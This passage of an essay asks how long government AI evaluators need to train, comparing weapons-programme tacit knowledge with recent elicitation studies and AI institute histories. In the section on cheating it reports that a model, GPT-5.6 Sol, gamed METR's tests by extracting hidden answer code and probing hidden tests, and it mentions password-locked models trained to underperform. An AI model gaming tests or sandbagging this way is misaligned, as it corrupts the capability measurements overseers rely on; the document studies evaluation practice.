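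Pakistan may be a better case for separating the two. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb that had already worked. Dennis adds that, if news reports are right, China supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Even so, Pakistan reportedly took several years to master one part of the device. Dennis thinks China's help made almost no difference to the programme's speed.

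If these accounts are accurate, a lack of skill alone delayed Pakistan by years. But they come from unnamed officials and journalists describing a secret programme, and Pakistan may also have lacked workshops and instruments. The case is suggestive, but I would not base a training budget on it.

Iraq's nuclear weapons programme seems to have begun in the mid-1970s. It had plenty of money, collected the published literature thoroughly, and bought specialised equipment and software from Western companies, but it still had no weapon by 1991. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, its main weakness was a lack of skilled people. However, Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which forced the programme onto a harder route to nuclear material. Because Iraq lacked nuclear material as well as skilled people, its roughly sixteen years of work cannot be used to estimate how long the skills take to learn.

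The step from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb went faster. It took the United States seven years, the Soviet Union four, Britain five, China three and France eight. By then each country had factories and a team that had already built a fission bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that this second step depends less on tacit knowledge. Alternatively, the teams' earlier experience may have carried over. Either way, how long a team's first success took may be a poor guide to how long its next will take.

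The same confusion can arise over AI institutes. An institute may take two years to produce its first reliable evaluation and spend half of that time waiting for computers, security clearances or an agreement with a company. Hands-on training would not have shortened the wait. An estimate of training time based on such an institute's history has to exclude these delays, just as one based on Britain's bomb project would have to exclude the time spent building reactors.

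### First tests that worked

Outside the United States, every country that had tested a nuclear weapon by 1995 appears to have succeeded the first time, which seems to contradict the whole argument. (North Korea's first test, in 2006, released less energy than a thousand tonnes of TNT, and most experts regard it as at least a partial failure.) Someone with knowledge of India's programme told MacKenzie and Spinardi that rumours of a failure before its successful 1974 test were false, though India had met a serious problem. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that these first-time successes count against a strong version of their view. If designers could learn only from other designers, France and China should have failed at least once.

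One explanation is that these countries failed earlier and on a smaller scale. Nuclear material was so expensive that no country wanted to waste it on a doubtful design. Los Alamos made more than 20,000 explosive castings for trials in eighteen months, because they cost very little compared with the plutonium. By the time a country was ready for its first full test, its staff had practised on the parts for years. Livermore had a supply of material, so it could test much sooner, seven months after it opened.

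If this explanation is right, the skill takes practice but not necessarily a teacher. People can apparently reinvent tacit knowledge without meeting anyone who has it, provided they can try things and measure what happens. That is encouraging for a government whose AI evaluators cannot get much time with a company's staff, because they could practise on open-weight models and check their work against published results.

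The builders also had relevant experience before they started. Khariton had worked on explosives during the war. Many American physicists of the 1930s had built their own radios as boys, and Dennis thinks this gave them a shared skill in electronics that nobody had to teach them at Los Alamos. An AI institute that recruits good software engineers gets a similar head start, because they will become competent sooner than graduates with no practical experience.

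Foreign training was another source of tacit knowledge. Carrigan (2007) argues in *Learning to build the bomb* that successful nuclear states almost never recruited foreigners for important work, but regularly sent their own scientists abroad early in their programmes. South Africa is her main example. Five of its laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and a later head of its atomic energy board worked on a German reactor. Nearly all this training was officially for peaceful purposes. A programme could therefore have had extensive contact with people in neighbouring fields without any contact with foreign weapons designers.

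It also helped the later countries to know that a bomb was possible. Before 1945 the German and Soviet governments were not convinced that a bomb was feasible enough to justify a huge effort, and Hiroshima removed that doubt. People who fail repeatedly will keep trying for longer if they know that someone else has succeeded. AI evaluators often lack this knowledge, because when a model fails at a dangerous task, no earlier success shows that it could have done better.

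### Three newcomers and a library

In 1964 Livermore ran an experiment on what people can learn from documents. It was called the *Nth Country Experiment*, after the question of which country would be the next, or nth, to get the bomb. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026), the laboratory picked three postdoctoral physicists because they knew nothing about nuclear weapons, and asked them to design one from public sources.

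They began in the university library and worked part-time for three years, submitting a design in 1967. Before telling them whether it was any good, the authorities sent them to lecture about it at government agencies and laboratories. A Livermore weapons designer then told them that it would have exploded with a force of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb. Nautilus concludes that the obstacle to countries getting the bomb was nuclear material, not scientific know-how.

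This result is hard to explain if the knowledge is almost wholly tacit. Three people with no teacher, no secret files and no previous experience did in three years of part-time work what the designers' testimony suggests took much longer.

But they produced only a design on paper, while the Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble making things. Nobody manufactured the parts or tested a device. Designing a first weapon that would produce a large explosion is also a much lower standard than designing the reliable, compact weapons that professionals worked on. Someone might likewise write a sensible plan for an AI evaluation after a few months of reading but be unable to carry it out.

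The three physicists also had help beyond public sources. When they wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and an intermediary passed the description to anonymous bomb designers, who calculated the result and sent it back. The designers did not teach them, but the physicists could propose something, learn that it would fail, and try again, which is a good part of what an apprentice gets from a laboratory. A country working only from published documents would not have had this feedback.

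This is probably the experiment's most useful detail for training AI evaluators, because it suggests that people can learn a lot from written questions and reliable answers, without sitting next to an expert or handling the real equipment. A company could offer something similar by running the tests that government evaluators propose and returning the full results. The evaluators would learn which of their ideas worked, though not how to run the model themselves.

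### Lasers, cyclotrons and a ringing crystal

Some of the difficulty with industry does not arise in laboratory science, because a university can usually buy or make the parts it needs to repeat an experiment. Collins began with lasers, in *The TEA Set* (1974). A Canadian defence laboratory had announced a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, and about half a dozen British laboratories tried to build their own.

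Collins found no laboratory that succeeded using written sources alone. All the successful laboratories had been in contact with someone who had already built a working laser. Talking to an intermediary who knew about the laser but had never built one did not help, and some laboratories failed even after contact with a successful builder. If this holds for AI evaluation, a government should choose carefully whom it sends to a company and whom they meet there. An hour with the engineer who ran the tests may be more useful than regular meetings with the policy staff.

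The study's obvious weakness is that the contact was not assigned at random. A well-connected laboratory may also have had better equipment and more skilled staff, and a laboratory that was close to success had more reason to make contact. The study included too few laboratories to separate these effects. Still, it is striking that no laboratory succeeded using documents alone, since the builders were professional physicists working on a device already described in print.

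The early history of the cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles, is similar. Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers about it, but Dennis reports that other institutions often could not build one without a student of Lawrence's, and that Merle Tuve, an outstanding experimental physicist in Washington, brought in a Berkeley graduate to make sure his would work. Tuve's decision is good evidence because he was spending his own institution's money, and he could understand the papers but evidently did not think they were enough.

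Collins (2001) studied attempts to repeat a measurement of sapphire. A small cylinder of sapphire crystal rings like a bell when set vibrating, and the longer it rings, the higher its quality factor, which matters to physicists who build gravitational-wave detectors. A group at Moscow State University reported a very long ringing time, and for about twenty years the best experimenters in the West could not match it. Collins interviewed scientists in the United States and watched the work at Glasgow University in the summer of 1999, when a Western group finally repeated the Russian result.

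Much of the difficulty lay in holding the crystal. Any support absorbs some of the vibration, and part of the skill is finding one that absorbs almost none. Contact between the scientists passed on some of this skill and gave the Western scientists grounds to trust the Russian claim. That trust may have mattered as much as the skill. A physicist who can't reproduce a number has to decide whether his own technique or the other laboratory's result is at fault, and he won't keep adjusting his apparatus for months if he suspects that the number is wrong.

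The twenty years are the time between a claim and its confirmation, not the time anyone needed to learn to hang up a crystal. They include years of distrust between laboratories, and Collins says only that shortfalls in tacit knowledge were "partly responsible" for the delay. Once the right people worked together, the remaining delay was far shorter than two decades.

If a company reports that its model solved a hard problem and a government institute's evaluators cannot get the same result, the company may have exaggerated, or the evaluators may lack the practical skill to reproduce it. A visit would help to settle which. An institute that had never reproduced anyone's results would have no good basis for saying the company's were wrong.

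### Moving a programme from one site to another

Research on biological weapons adds organisation to the things a document cannot convey. In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) examined past state programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo. She argues that information and expertise were not enough for success, which also depended on how a programme organised its work, how its managers behaved and whether its staff could talk to each other.

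Her later book drew on interviews with people who had taken part in the American and Soviet programmes. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) reviews it at length. Philip Egert points out there that both countries suffered long delays, repeated failures and extra costs when they moved work between sites, even though the old and new sites belonged to the same state and nobody had to steal the documents. One example is the plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which took over work begun elsewhere in the Soviet Union.

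Secrecy seems to have made this worse. In her account, the Soviet authorities avoided direct links between sites so that nobody would know too much about the whole programme. As a result, people who had met a problem at one site could not easily warn their successors at another. Kathleen Vogel, who has worked closely with Ouagrham-Gormley, similarly criticises threat assessments that count materials and equipment but leave out the social setting in which people use them.

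The delays therefore don't measure how long one person takes to learn. A skilled scientist who moves to a new site might lose the technician who noticed when something was wrong, or the colleague who knew why the team had dropped a step. Governments may face the same problem when they hire evaluators one at a time from AI companies. Each recruit brings his own skill but leaves behind his team and its tools, so he will probably be less productive for a while than his record suggests.

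Jacques Hymans, another reviewer in the collection by Eden and colleagues, admires the book but sees two gaps in it. It never defines what would have counted as success, so readers cannot tell how high the barriers were. It also leaves unclear how the Soviet programme achieved anything if it was as badly organised as the book describes. Hymans wonders whether the programme's size and fragmentation protected scientists from interference. His objections do not cast doubt on the reported delays, but they make it hard to say that poor organisation caused them, or to estimate how many years it added.

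### When a skill becomes a machine

A team can also stop needing a skill when somebody builds it into equipment. The polymerase chain reaction (PCR), which biologists developed in the 1980s, makes many copies of a piece of DNA. At first, Dennis writes, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" who could get it to work. Today laboratories buy a machine, and new staff learn to use it. The same has happened with particle accelerators, which companies now sell for industrial use.

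PCR is the best argument against assuming that AI evaluation will always need long practice. An estimate of training times based on the first PCR technicians would soon have been far too high. MacKenzie and Spinardi likewise argue that experience with weapons in the 1940s is not a safe guide to the present, because people keep turning tacit skills into explicit procedures and machines.

Some missing knowledge is easy to write down. Iran had the materials to make centrifuges for enriching uranium, but many of the machines were destroying themselves. Its engineers eventually worked out that technicians were assembling the parts with bare hands, and that the traces of sweat were enough to unbalance a machine spinning so fast. Carrigan estimates that this delayed the programme by probably weeks. The knowledge was tacit, but of the relational kind, and could be passed on in a sentence once someone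 had noticed it. Stories like this show that documents leave things out, but not that those things take years to learn.

Critics of the black-box view reply that machines rarely remove the need for skill altogether. Ouagrham-Gormley, as Egert summarises her book in the reviews by Eden and colleagues, rejects the idea that anyone can get good results from modern equipment. Iraq's purchases support her view. PCR supports it only partly, because a technician can now run the reaction without knowing much about it, although someone still has to recognise a contaminated sample or an implausible result.

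A downloadable benchmark with its scaffold does for AI evaluation what the PCR machine did for biology, so the slowest parts of the Soviet and British cases have no close equivalent. The remaining work is to judge whether the score is credible.

Equipment can take over more of that work when the task is stable. PCR is the same reaction every time, so manufacturers could keep improving one machine for it. AI models keep changing, so evaluators may repeatedly turn their skill into software and then find that testing a new model requires a skill the software lacks.

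## Experiments on how far test results depend on elicitation

If evaluators have skills that documents leave out, those skills should be easiest to measure in elicitation, because two people can test the same model on the same tasks and compare their scores. Since 2025, researchers have often tested one model under different conditions, and have sometimes found very large differences in score. Nearly all of these experiments change the settings or the software rather than the people. They show that a score depends a great deal on how someone sets up the test, but they don't show that people need years to learn to set one up.

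### How evaluators raise a score

Evaluators usually start by asking a plain question and taking one answer. Then they add help, beginning with whatever costs least.

Improving the prompt takes almost no effort. The evaluator might tell the model to plan before acting, split the task into parts, or check its answer before submitting it. The next step is to give the model tools such as a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access. A model that gets a long calculation wrong when it has to write the answer directly may easily get it right if it can write a short program.

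The evaluator can also let the model try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model that solves a task 5 percent of the time therefore has about a 40 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Whether one success in ten should count depends on the threat. Someone breaking into a computer can tell which attempt worked, but someone who asks for a chemical procedure ten times may not know which answer is right.

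The evaluator can also make a single attempt longer. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when an attempt exceeds that limit, the scaffold has to shorten the text. It can drop the oldest part or use compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work and continues from the summary.

The rest of the scaffold also affects test results. In ReAct, a common simple design, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. More elaborate designs divide the work between copies of the model, with one planning, another acting and a third reviewing progress. Fine-tuning, unlike scaffolding, changes the model's parameters by training it on extra examples. It can remove a model's tendency to refuse requests, but outsiders can fine-tune a model only if its weights are open or the company helps.

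Elicitation techniques that help with one model may not help with the next. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compares an elaborate prompt with a simple instruction to reason step by step. With GPT-4o, the elaborate prompt got 97 of 100 problems right and the simple one 93. With the newer GPT-5, tested on the full set of about 1,300 problems, the elaborate prompt scored 94.0 percent and the simple one 96.4. The differences are small, but an evaluator who kept using the prompt that worked better on GPT-4o would have got slightly worse results on GPT-5 than with the simple instruction.

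Prompts may also matter less than the software around the model. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, cites an experiment by Lin and colleagues that measured the effect of each part of this software, called a scaffold. Long-term memory added 5.6 percentage points, tools 3.3 and middleware (the code between the model and its tools) 2.2. Changing only the model's standing instructions lowered the score by 2.3 points. One team can give another its memory and tools as a file, so a score gap that comes from them is weak evidence of how long people need to train.

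### Two attempts to write the method down

METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, published elicitation guidelines in 2024. Under these guidelines, evaluators first do some basic elicitation on a development set (the tasks used for tuning), then sort the remaining failures by how easily someone could fix them.

METR called a failure "spurious" if it had nothing to do with the model's underlying ability. A bug might cut off the instructions, or the model might refuse on ethical grounds or submit an answer without checking it despite having plenty of budget left. METR wanted evaluators to fix all of these, even during the final test. A "real" failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators were supposed to try to fix real failures on the development set but leave them uncorrected in the final test. A "tradeoff"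 failure is easy to fix on one task, but the fix might cause trouble on others. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget.

METR also proposed that evaluators stop working on elicitation once they have removed all the spurious failures and addressed every other major cause of failure, or the five most important if new ones keep appearing. They would then declare that they did not expect another team to do much better, and ideally another team would try to.

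Beginners could do much of this work, since METR expected that attentive people with no knowledge of the subject could spot and correct the spurious failures that come from a model's habits. The tradeoffs look harder, because someone has to decide, for example, whether a transcript shows the model giving up on an approach too early or sticking with a bad one too long. METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It had not yet carried out a full evaluation this way or tested whether the types of failure behaved as it expected.

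METR now reports results from a standard suite of tasks in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and it enlarged the suite for the current version. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports that METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original study and less on the others, and that it treats the published figures as reasonable lower bounds. For tests of agents, the international best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026) refers readers to a later METR protocol and to American government guidance.

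The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published its own checklist in July 2025, according to its *Science of Evaluations* page. Its researchers had found that elicitation methods were inconsistent and transferred poorly between models and tasks, which made it hard to build on earlier work. One team spent two months standardising practice across the institute.

Under UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, an experiment needs a baseline, a planned type of analysis and a pilot study. Researchers have to watch for differences between the tasks they tune on and the tasks they score, and keep answers from leaking between the two. They report what failed as well as what worked, so that colleagues don't repeat what failed. They also look for egregious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly and try every prompting technique that might help. Newcomers can try only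 the techniques they have heard of, so the last instruction works better with a list or an experienced colleague.

UK AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft", and a working group is still developing norms for its more intuitive parts. These parts may be tacit knowledge that the institute could not write down, or the institute may not have finished writing, since it spent only two months on its checklist.

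### What a larger budget buys

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) asked how often a model fails only because the evaluators stopped it too soon. The team, mostly from the AI Security Institute, ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks with the same simple scaffold. Each model attempted each task ten times, five times with feedback on whether each answer was correct and five times without. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt.

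| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
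| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains varied widely between models. The FrontierMath gain was measured on only 12 problems, so it amounts to between one and two problems. The small gain on TerminalBench also depends on the token budget at which the comparison starts. Some evaluators use budgets of under a million tokens for TerminalBench, and a UK AISI summary reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25 percent.

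Letting models submit more than one answer raised scores on every benchmark. Between the first submission and the best later one, average scores rose by 6.4 points on FrontierMath and 17.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On the exam, the gain was 25.2 points when the model was told whether its answers were right, and 9.3 when it was not. Evaluators therefore have to decide whether a real attacker would get such feedback. McFadyen and colleagues credited a model with success if any of its answers was correct, even if it later submitted a different one. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks.

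One study offers something close to a written rule for choosing a token budget. It plots the share of attempts that have succeeded by each number of tokens and measures the slope at the end of the curve. If a tenfold increase in tokens would add less than one percentage point at that rate, it treats growth as weak. In a separate set of hacking challenges, all ten models tested were still improving faster than that at 50 million tokens. A trainee could apply this rule in his first week, but it doesn't show whether a different scaffold would have produced a higher curve.

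The institute found the same thing in work with Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber skills. UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8 percent of the institute's tasks only when it raised the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost around $10. Until late 2025, many models stopped improving early, so a larger budget mostly wasted money. An evaluator with two years' experience would have sensibly learned to keep budgets small, but that rule had just become outdated.

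Raising the token limit on a test is not always worthwhile. UK AISI calculates its cyber time horizons with a cap of only 2.5 million tokens, yet Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeed nearly every time on the longest tasks in that suite, so the institute needs harder tasks there more than longer runs.

### What a different scaffold buys

Starace, an independent researcher, tested three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The scaffolds were a plain ReAct loop, a scaffold with separate planning, acting and reviewing roles, and one that writes a plan and then carries it out. He ran five models on 139 questions, three times each, and registered his predictions beforehand.

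The choice of scaffold changed Claude Opus 4.7's score by up to 28 percentage points on the harder questions. It changed GPT-5.5's score by only 4 to 6 points. Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on the scaffold, but among Anthropic's models, the strongest gained the most from structure on the harder questions. He had also expected the plan-first scaffold to do best on tasks with files, but it didn't. If careful predictions fail like this, even experienced evaluators probably have to try several scaffolds on each new model.

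The 28-point gap on the harder questions excludes attempts that broke because of a software defect. The defect stopped many of Opus's attempts with the two more elaborate scaffolds. When Starace counted those attempts as wrong answers, the gap was 14 points. On the easier questions, excluding them reduced the gap from 13 points to 3. He reported both versions. The plain scaffold also had a web browser where the others had a search tool, so some of the difference may come from the tools.

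Other comparisons give mixed results on how much scaffolds matter. Starace cites a 2025 study by Pimpale and colleagues in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a set of programming problems, with little elicitation and 62.2 percent with more. But *Harness Engineering* notes that a deliberately minimal scaffold has since reached about 74 percent on the same benchmark with a frontier model. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that the specialised scaffolds Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers did no better than METR's default scaffolds, at least for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

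This last result is encouraging for a government institute because a small outside team matched the developers' own products, using scaffolds that included the simple ReAct loop. METR is experienced, however, and the comparison doesn't show how well a new team would have done.

### One model, two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. Human testers can solve every game, and the score reflects how few actions the player needs compared with people. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same private games, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent.

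OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that its staff were puzzled when an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8 percent on the benchmark. The model had finished a Pokémon game and, according to OpenAI, solved a long-standing problem in mathematics. The staff read some of its attempts and saw that it thought for a long time before each move and made little progress.

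OpenAI's staff noticed that ARC Prize's standard harness discarded the private reasoning of the model, Sol, after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. The staff changed two settings so that the harness kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

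This is OpenAI's own account, and the company benefits from higher scores. But ARC Prize's later results for Astra, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, are consistent with it. They include scores for the standard harness and for a "Provider Adapter" harness that uses OpenAI's features for keeping reasoning and compacting long conversations. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

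| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
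| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two famous scores come from different effort levels. At the same effort level, scores with the two harnesses differed by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 at high effort. Effort affected scores a lot in the standard harness and hardly at all in the adapter. An evaluator with only the standard harness might have concluded that Astra needed a lot of reasoning to play these games, when it actually needed access to its earlier reasoning.

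ARC Prize deliberately designed the standard harness to compare all companies' models through the same minimal interface, leaving each model to decide what to write down. That is a reasonable way to rank models, but a government that wants to know what a dangerous user could achieve should care more about the higher score, because that user will turn on whichever settings work.

Readers can easily miss the difference between a model's performance and the effect of its harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including The Next Web, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, though Sol had played in the standard harness and Astra had not. Part of the apparent progress between the two models came from this change of software. An evaluator would need to notice this before briefing a minister.

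### When the answer depends on what counts as cheating

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task as intended. Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer in one task, and used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests in another.

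| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not reliable |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that this would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. But the rule may understate a model's ability, since a model that steals an answer might have been able to find it honestly. Excluding attempts that involve cheating removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and the interval then stretches to more than five years of full-time work. Counting these attempts as successes gives a model the same credit for finding the answer key as for writing the program.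 When the test is meant to measure hacking ability, though, finding the answer key may be the skill that a government is worried about.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend that Sol was probably not far beyond other models in software and research. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post, but METR says their review did not change its conclusions.

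It's hard to see how a manual could have settled this. METR followed its written rule, then judged that the result was not good enough to rely on. A less experienced team might have just reported 11.3 hours. But any careful person who calculated all three figures would have noticed that they were far apart, and a course can teach the ordinary statistical practice of calculating a result under several assumptions.

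### Academic tests of old models

Governments also learn about AI from academic papers, which often describe models that are no longer the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) found 18,574 papers published from 2022 to early April 2026 that evaluated language models in medicine, law, programming, education or scientific reasoning. They compared the models in each paper with the best model publicly available at the time of testing, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

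The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one, a larger gap than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 on the same index. The gap between tested models and the best model grew by about 4 points a year. These figures rely on estimated test dates for most papers, because only 18.4 percent of those available in full included them. The median gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index. Authors who report dates may be more careful about choosing models, or the estimated dates may be too late. Either would make the 10.45-point figure a poor guide to what careful researchers do.

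The papers often left out settings too. Among those that tested reasoning models and were available in full, 21.2 percent reported whether reasoning was on. About half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general. A harness changed Astra's score by 45 points at the same effort, so a paper's results are hard to interpret if it doesn't describe its set-up.

Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any tests, so they can't say how many conclusions would change with a better model. They also don't know why researchers chose the models they did. Limited money, limited access and slow publication could each produce this pattern even if the researchers were skilled. A new government evaluator can avoid much of the problem by testing a current model and recording the date and settings.

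### What the gaps say about people

The largest gaps came from things that an experienced person can explain in a few minutes, such as allowing 50 million tokens, keeping the model's reasoning and trying more than one scaffold. In Collins's terms this is relational knowledge, which people could write down but hadn't. OpenAI published its explanation in late July, and in September ARC Prize reported results with a harness that had both features.

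Access also accounts for some of the advantage. OpenAI's staff knew how the company trained and deployed its models, so they could recognise what the standard harness was missing. For the Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning, a version without safeguards and a guide to setting up its own coding harness. An experienced evaluator without these might have done worse than an inexperienced one who had them.

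Noticing that something is wrong may depend more on experience. OpenAI's staff looked into Sol's games because the score seemed too low for a model that had done so well elsewhere, and they had seen the same problem in other people's benchmarks. The evaluators who found refusals in their Cybench transcripts started from a similar suspicion. A trainee who had read about both cases might be suspicious the next time, or might still accept a low score because it came from a respected test. Both accounts come from people who noticed a problem, and nobody wrote up the occasions when equally experienced people missed one.

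There seems to be no published study that gives novice and experienced evaluators the same model and compares the performance they elicit. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which invited proposals for evaluation research until April 2025, listed how to measure the human effort in prompting and scaffold design as an open question. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, by staff of the AI Security Institute, notes that a pass rate doesn't show how much more a model would achieve with each extra unit of engineering effort. Without such measurements, the claim that evaluators need years of practice rests on analogy and their own testimony, much as the same claim about weapons designers did.

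The missing experiment would not be very difficult to run. A government could recruit good software engineers who had never evaluated a model, and evaluators with at least two years' experience. Everyone would get the same model, tasks and token budget, and would have two weeks to work, about as long as METR spent tuning a scaffold. They would develop their methods on one set of tasks, and the organisers would score them on another. Half of each group would also receive a good checklist and a collection of old cases, to test how much these documents reduced any difference between the groups.

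The organisers would need to know the right answers. They could plant faults in the test, such as a harness that discards reasoning or a task that reveals its solution, and count how many each person found. They could also include a "password-locked" model, which METR's guidelines suggest as a check. Its makers train it to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, so the organisers know how well it can do and can measure the elicitation gap directly. A locked model may be harder or easier to elicit than an ordinary one, so testing with it should be only one part of the exercise.

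If scores within each group had a standard deviation of 10 points, 17 people per group would give about a four-in-five chance of detecting a 10-point difference. The experiment would take 34 people two weeks, or 68 person-weeks, which is little time compared with several years of training for a whole team. Finding out whether the checklist helped newcomers more than experienced evaluators would take several times as many people. Recruiting experienced evaluators might be the hardest part, since there are few of them and they are busy testing models.

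If newcomers with the checklist did as well as veterans, a government could spend less on long training and more on access and computing power. If veterans still found more faults and got higher scores, that would be the first direct evidence for the value of years of practice. The organisers should then repeat the experiment on the next generation of models. If the veterans' lead disappeared, that would suggest that evaluators need regular access more than a long apprenticeship.

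## How quickly government AI institutes became able to test models

Several governments have built teams of evaluators since 2023, and some of their early milestones are public. The dates show how long a new institute needed before it could publish something, but not how long its staff needed to learn the work, because an institute can hire people who learned it elsewhere.

### Six months to a first result

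Britain founded its institute in November 2023, and the United States announced one the same month. Institutes do not announce everything they test, so they may have first tested unreleased models earlier than the dates given here.

| Milestone | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023 | Announced November 2023 |
| First test of an unreleased model | By June 2024 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | By October 2024 (an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tested jointly with Britain) |
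| First published results | May 2024 | November 2024 (the same joint test) |
| First method or finding of its own | May 2024 (Inspect, software for running evaluations) | January 2025 (stronger attacks for hijacking AI agents) |
| Technical staff in 2026 | More than 100 | Fewer than Britain |
| Annual budget in 2026 | £66 million | $10 million |

Britain's AI Security Institute published its first results, covering four models, about six months after it opened. That slightly understates the preparation time, because the institute grew out of a taskforce that the government had set up earlier in 2023. In its account of its first year, the institute wrote that it still had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined attacker would. Its staff therefore could not yet say that a low score was the best a model could do.

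The American institute's first published test was a joint one, so it is hard to say what the institute could have done alone at that point.

The EU AI Office does not fit in the table. The European Commission set it up in early 2024 mainly to apply the EU's AI Act, and its power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began only in August 2026. It can demand access to a model and appoint outside experts to test it, so it may become good at buying evaluations without learning to do them well itself. Its age is therefore very weak evidence of how long evaluators take to train.

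### Two institutes of the same age

Britain has spent far more on its institute than the United States has. UK AISI says its funding is £66 million a year. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that the government granted it £240 million in 2025, and The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports another £120 million in the October 2026 budget.

Salaries probably account for a fairly small part of the annual budget. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that staff below the senior leadership can earn at most £145,000. If 100 technical staff all earned that, their pay would come to £14.5 million, or 22 percent of the budget. Even with pensions and taxes added, most of the money must go on computing, contractors, grants and other staff, which a government would also need to fund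 if it wanted a similar institute.

The American centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has struggled more than its British counterpart. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has also served as its acting director since then. By August, Congress was asking why the centre had stopped publishing its test results.

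In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee approved a bill in June that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding.

CAISSI and Britain's institute are both three years old, so age cannot explain why only Britain's publishes its reports. CAISSI's staff may be as skilled as Britain's, but outsiders can't judge that from unpublished reports. If evaluators learn mostly from experienced colleagues, departures are damaging because a junior evaluator may lose the person teaching them.

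### Where the skill came from

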